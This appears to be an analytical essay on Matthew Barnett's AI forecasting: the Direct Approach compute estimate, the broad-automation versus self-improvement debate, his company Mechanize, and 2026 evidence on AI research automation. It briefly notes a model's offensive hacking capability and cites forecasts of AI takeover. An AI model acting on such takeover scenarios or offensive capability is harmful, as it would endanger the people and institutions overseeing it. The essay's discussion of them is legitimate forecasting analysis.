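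In the comments, one reader repeated the old objection that regulation would delay the use of AI across the economy, but not the date at which AI could cause a catastrophe. Barnett suggested that a tax on AI chips would slow both. Another commenter replied that effective computing power, which combines better hardware and better algorithms, was doubling more than once a year, so even a 100% tax would cause a delay of only months. Barnett had harsher measures in mind, and gave more than a 10% chance to controls that would cut the largest developers' effective computing power by over 99%. A 99% cut is between six and seven doublings, so at one doubling a year it would cause a delay of more than six years, in the middle of his range. His estimate therefore depends on governments imposing extreme controls on development, because ordinary taxes or rules about deployment would not delay dangerous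 AI that much.

After Barnett conceded the bet, a commenter told him to shorten his timeline again, to the dates in the post he had bet against. He declined, explaining that his timeline depended on how AGI was defined. His median for AI that scored very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years, while his median for AI that radically transformed the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought there was a good chance of that transformation in the 2030s, but he also gave weight to later dates because war, regulation or other factors could delay it.

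This defence is reasonable, because the milestones were only necessary steps towards AGI. In 2022 Barnett had argued that AGI could hardly be imminent while AI still failed at maths word problems and dishwashing. Losing on the maths milestone removed one reason to doubt short timelines, but it didn't show that they were right.

### The Direct Approach

In February 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu published the model behind the 2037 median, which they called the Direct Approach, in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. It estimates how much computing power it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert cannot tell from a human's. They assumed that a model nobody can distinguish from a competent person must be competent. For example, if a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and most games are shorter than that, the program must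 play about as well as a grandmaster. But a program can be competent and still easy to tell from a human, as superhuman Go programs are. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on the computing power needed for competence, not a best guess.

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Its loss is its average surprise at the token that actually comes next. Some of that surprise is unavoidable, because people do not write predictably. The rest is reducible loss, which more data and computing power can remove, and this is also the quantity that gives the model away. In symbols,

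H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q),

where p is human text, q is the model, H(p) is the unavoidable part and D(p‖q) is the reducible loss. An ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities, gains D(p‖q) units of evidence per token on average. The units are nats, which measure evidence in natural logarithms.

The size of the reducible loss comes from a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to more than 400 language models:

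L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28.

Here N is the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable values), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the unavoidable loss. A is about 406 and B about 411. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the second term is about 0.08 and the third about 0.16. Together they give a reducible loss of roughly 0.25 nats per token. Odds of ten to one require ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so an ideal judge would identify Chinchilla after about nine tokens. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper, a model's reducible loss would have to be only 0.00023 nats per token.

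Reducing the loss that far is extremely expensive. With the best split between parameters and data, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much computing power. But human judges miss most of the evidence that an ideal judge would use. Barnett and Besiroglu represented this with a slowdown factor, by which they divided the evidence a person takes from each token. A judge who is 50 times slower needs about 470 tokens to identify Chinchilla, and a model can fool that judge for 10,000 tokens with a loss of 0.0115 nats. The factor changes the answer enormously:

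| Judge's slowdown | Computing power for a 10,000-token text |
|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | about 10^43 FLOP |
| 10 | about 10^37 FLOP |
| 50 | about 10^32 FLOP |
| 250 | about 10^28 FLOP |

Nobody had measured the slowdown factor, so the forecast used averaged guesses from Epoch staff, with 70% of the probability between about 10 and 290. The corresponding range for the required length of text was about 3,000 to 142,000 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed narrowing the estimate of the slowdown factor with an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop once they were 90% sure who or what had written it.

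Barnett also suggested estimating the factor by asking how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently. Someone who thinks it could write a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a factor between 10 and 50. For a short paper of 4,000 tokens, that gives roughly 10^30 to 10^34 FLOP. This is close to Barnett's own central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, for which he gave 10^40 as a firm upper limit. The largest training run at the time had used about 10^25 FLOP. The model converted such figures into dates by adding forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress.

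The forecast dates were therefore uncertain too. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) reported a median of 2033 from the online version of the model. When the researchers assumed that judges were only two to five times slower than ideal, the median moved to 2076. When they required ten times as much convincing text, it moved to 2057.

The constants were also wrong. In April 2024 Besiroglu and others at Epoch rebuilt DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that the original formula did not fit it. DeepMind had also reported its constants with a precision that would have required about 600,000 data points, but it had only around 400. In the new fit, more of the loss is unavoidable, so Chinchilla's reducible loss falls from 0.25 nats to about 0.15, and further reductions take less compute. For a judge 50 times slower than ideal, the requirement in the table drops from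 10^32 to about 10^30 FLOP. Convergence Analysis put the new constants into an older version of the forecast, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. That version used different assumptions from the online one, so the ten-year shift is more informative than either date.

The formula came from internet text, and nobody knew whether it would hold for scientific papers or for computing budgets millions of times larger. With the original constants, the 10^32 case would also require about 10^17 tokens of training text, roughly a hundred thousand times what Chinchilla used and far more than the public internet contains. One commenter pointed out that important papers go beyond all earlier ones, so a model that imitates papers well might only repeat what people already know. Barnett replied that he wanted to measure reliable thinking over long texts, and that models already wrote things not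 in their training data.

Another commenter said that science requires looking at the world, not just reading about it. Barnett agreed and said that a model could reason as well as a scientist without immediately having a large economic effect. He called it questionable to assume that transformative AI would follow soon after good reasoning. He thought the Direct Approach would most likely be useless for forecasting, but that existing forecasting models were probably worse.

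Loss became a public issue again in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use it to set common limits. No company would cross a limit until it could monitor its models well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought loss was a good candidate for one of the measures to use. Pachocki's figures somewhat support the premise of the Direct Approach. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), loss on OpenAI's private code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, at which point its models began to solve open mathematical problems.

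Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and helps predict how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he argued that loss doesn't measure the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and teaches it to solve science problems and write code. Much of what makes current models capable comes from this stage. He added that loss is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's figures, as reported by The Rupture Brief, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

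Kaplan was writing about limits on AI development, but his point also applies to Barnett's forecast. The Direct Approach would have put GPT-4o and o1 equally far from transformative AI, although o1 was the model that passed the bet's threshold on MATH. The upper limit can still hold, because a model that learns science through reinforcement learning does not have to imitate scientists perfectly. But the limit could then be far above what developers need, and it would be little help in predicting when they will build transformative AI.

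## Broad automation against self-improvement, 2025 to 2026

When Barnett defended the Direct Approach in 2023, he allowed that AI might reason as well as a scientist without soon having a large economic effect. In early 2025, Epoch AI published *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Barnett and his colleague Ege Erdil. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all named scientific research as a main way for AI to benefit the world. Erdil and Barnett expected more value from broad automation, meaning AI that does ordinary work across the whole economy.

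### What research adds to growth

American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attributed about half of this to capital deepening, or giving each worker more equipment. Total factor productivity, the growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain, contributed 0.8 percentage points. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics traces about 0.2 of those points to research funded by private firms. Erdil and Barnett added another 0.2 for public research, which brought research's share of the total growth to about a fifth. Better management and learning on the job account for much of what remains.

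On these figures, ordinary labour matters far more than research. In the US economy, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett put at roughly five times the effect of 1% more research. Firms also spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett acknowledged that research would have half the effect of labour under a well-known 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which credits all productivity growth to research.

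One commenter objected that the historical figures reflect the limits of human researchers, who can hold only a few things in mind at once and take 28 years to grow up and train, and that AI would remove those limits. Another asked whether curing all disease wasn't worth more than any amount of routine work. Barnett replied that he had not called technological progress unimportant, only claimed that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating other labour, because new technology also needs infrastructure, tools and people to put it to use. This answers the question about disease better than the objection about human limits, because an estimate of the effect of 1% more research, made while the number of researchers was growing slowly, is weak evidence about the effect of a millionfold increase.

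Erdil and Barnett also argued that AI able to replace researchers could replace most other workers. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from a US occupational survey and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They reasoned that by the time AI could do the whole job, it would already have taken over a great deal of routine work.

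Medical scientists are a convenient example because they need laboratories, while AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, though they still have to plan long projects and coordinate with colleagues. A critic gave several reasons why AI researchers' jobs might be automated early. Their salaries are so high that even an expensive AI replacement would pay for itself, few regulations protect them, and AI companies hold detailed records of how the work is done. Mistakes are also more tolerable in research than in surgery, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones.

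### Whether computing power would stop the loop

If AI automated its own research first, the share of growth that research contributed in the past would matter less. AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips could find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers. Erdil and Barnett thought this loop was about as likely as not to accelerate if research needed only researchers' effort. But research also needs data from experiments, which require computing power. AI software was becoming three to four times more efficient each year, and the computing power used for experiments was growing at about the same rate. Erdil and Barnett took the similar rates as a sign that the two are connected, though they admitted that nobody had a good estimate of how closely.

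The missing number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. One estimate for labour and equipment in US manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett said that a value this low in AI research would end the acceleration before software became ten times more efficient.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replied to this argument within weeks. It used a standard economic formula for two inputs that partly replace each other:

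Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. An elasticity of σ gives ρ = 1 − 1/σ, so manufacturing's elasticity of 0.7 gives a ρ of about −0.4. If ρ is negative and research labour grows without limit while computing power stays fixed, the second term approaches zero and the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ).

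| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

The limit in the table applies to the speed of improvement and does not by itself cap the total. Forethought defined a software explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective computing power within a year, without new hardware. At three- to fourfold a year, that gain would normally take eight to eleven years. The manufacturing figure therefore rules out such an explosion, but a slightly higher elasticity would permit it.

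Forethought gave several reasons to expect a higher value. Economists' estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, and nobody knows whether they hold when it changes by a factor of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought also addressed the objection that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. It pointed out that the number of those the world can run has fallen over ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms have kept improving. This weakens the objection but doesn't show that progress would continue without more chips, because total computing power for experiments grew enormously over the same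 period.

Forethought put the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%. Erdil and Barnett had called it unlikely without giving a number, and Forethought was unsure whether the two sides disagreed.

### The most valuable use and the first dangerous one

Erdil and Barnett concluded that takeoff would be "diffuse and salient". They expected waves of automation to displace workers and change public opinion well before AI brought explosive growth or medical breakthroughs. They advised people to plan for machines to take over jobs across several years or decades.

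Critics replied that the most economically valuable kind of automation might not be the first to become dangerous. Even if broad automation added more to growth, automating research on chips, weapons and AI might add more to a country's power, so competing governments would put it first. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a similar risk that companies might focus on automating AI research and speed it up before most of the world noticed.

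In his replies to commenters, Barnett discussed economic output and did not answer this objection. Erdil and Barnett had argued that a firm keeps little of the value its research creates, and so has little reason to use its AI for research. That is true of much biology, but less so of an AI company improving its own models, because the company can use the results immediately and keep them secret. It can also improve its models without selling anything, so the public might not see automation coming.

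### Barnett's dates and his new company

Erdil and Barnett gave their forecasts in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast that Epoch released on 28 March 2025. Barnett thought he might have the shortest timelines at Epoch. He expected US growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years running in 10 to 15 years, or around 2035 to 2040. Erdil estimated about 35 years, or roughly 2060. Barnett's median for 30% growth was 20 years or slightly more, partly because he was only 70% to 80% sure that even AI as good as humans at everything would bring such growth. That median was very close to the 2047 he had given in 2022 for a similar threshold.

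They disagreed about how soon AI would gain ordinary competence. Erdil saw rapid progress in mathematics and programming but little in carrying out plans and recovering from mistakes. He connected this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines. He expected AI to take longer to match the abilities that nearly all humans share, because evolution has had a very long time to perfect them. Barnett had watched an AI agent called Operator get stuck in loops on web pages and agreed that the weakness was real, but thought developers might fix it within a few years.

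Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize in 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, introducing Erdil and Besiroglu on his show, described the company as "dedicated to automating all work". Mechanize began with software. According to *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, it builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents add features to programs, deploy them and debug unfamiliar code. The system grades the results, and AI developers use the grades for training and testing. One test gives an agent 24 hours to write, from scratch, a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance games console.

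Investors valued Mechanize at $500 million in April 2026. By August, Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026). Under the planned terms, Mechanize would keep its technology and license it to Google, which would hire some of the staff. In September, IT之家 reported that Google had completed the deal and that Besiroglu had been working at DeepMind since August (*谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*, 2026).

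Barnett therefore had a financial interest in the views he was defending. The 2025 essay advised AI companies to work on ordinary office tasks instead of Nobel-level reasoning, and Mechanize then sold them the means to train AI for ordinary work. Training environments are also more valuable if a shortage of data holds AI back. But Barnett had doubted runaway self-improvement since 2019, long before he could profit from doubting it. Mechanize's early focus on programming also counts somewhat against the essay's argument, since it suggests that AI developers wanted to automate work close to their own first. However, programming is also a large and well-paid occupation, so broad automation might reasonably start there.

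After Mechanize was founded, Erdil said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that AI was "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering by itself. By May 2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article on the company's figures. Claude's success rate on open-ended coding problems rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. Barnett's optimism about AI's competence has held up better than Erdil's caution, at least in software.

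Those figures came from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, which started a wide debate about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic thought the most likely outcome was that engineering would keep getting faster while humans stayed in control of research. On 7 June Barnett called self-improvement "an overrated risk vector due to data and compute bottlenecks". He was repeating the position of the 2025 essay, but now applied it to risk, where his critics had found the essay weakest.

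### Jumps and leads in 2026

The clearest jump of the year was in hacking. In June Epoch AI estimated, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more as discontinuities, so seven months falls far short. But that threshold suits ships and aeroplanes better than AI. If an ability doubles every six months, a ten-year jump means a millionfold gain at once, and almost anything smaller would count as continuous. Seven months is also longer than the shortest lead that Kokotajlo once thought might be decisive, although he meant a lead over rivals, not over a trend.

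Sebastian Raschka calculated in December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in general ability. This supports Barnett's expectation that no project would leap far ahead, but the comparison leaves out models that companies keep to themselves, which matter most if the danger comes from secret research. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expresses doubt that self-improvement will lead to a fast takeoff, but still describes two or perhaps three laboratories forming an oligopoly with access to the best models.

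Results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar interactive environments, are harder to interpret. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every environment, while leading models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The March and November scores are consistent with either a steady climb or a single leap, and the test is too new to have a long earlier trend for comparison. However, two companies reached similar scores within a month of each other, so neither was alone in having the ability.

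### AI doing AI research

OpenAI reported in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast, but it need not double the speed of research. Even if 46% of all research work now took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.9 times as fast, and less after counting the time people spend checking the results. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects humans to remain a bottleneck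 because much of their work lies between the tasks that anyone can specify.

The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. It credited the above-trend result of one Gemini model to more computing power and investment, as Barnett's argument would predict. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements rather than a remark in an interview, though the situation may have changed by November.

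The evidence so far fits Barnett's claim that computing power still limits AI research. It is less informative about what would happen if agents could do all of the work, which would remove the remaining human delays and leave only the limits on experiments. Patel, an investor in Mechanize, spent a year and a half arguing that poor learning ability holds models back, but now expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

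### Strong AI and ordinary growth

The economy has changed much less than AI. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that US output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*), compared with the 1.9% average that Erdil and Barnett had used as their starting point. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%. That gain comes from construction and equipment, so it would appear even if nobody used the AI for work.

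This combination fits the deployment delay Barnett has expected since 2021. Because his date for 5% growth is still about a decade away, ordinary growth in 2026 is consistent with his forecast but only weakly supports it.

Christiano's 2018 forecast is harder to defend. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one. For output to double during 2030 and still meet that condition, the four-year doubling would have had to begin by the start of 2026, with growth of about 19% a year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless the world economy responds slowly even to very powerful AI. A participant in the earlier debate had recognised this tension, and recalled Christiano saying that AGI within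 ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff.

Ordinary economic growth isn't evidence for Barnett's view over Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that he expected growth of about 5% a year to continue until AI suddenly killed everyone. Barnett and Yudkowsky differ more about jobs, since Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would displace workers on a large scale before its effects became explosive.
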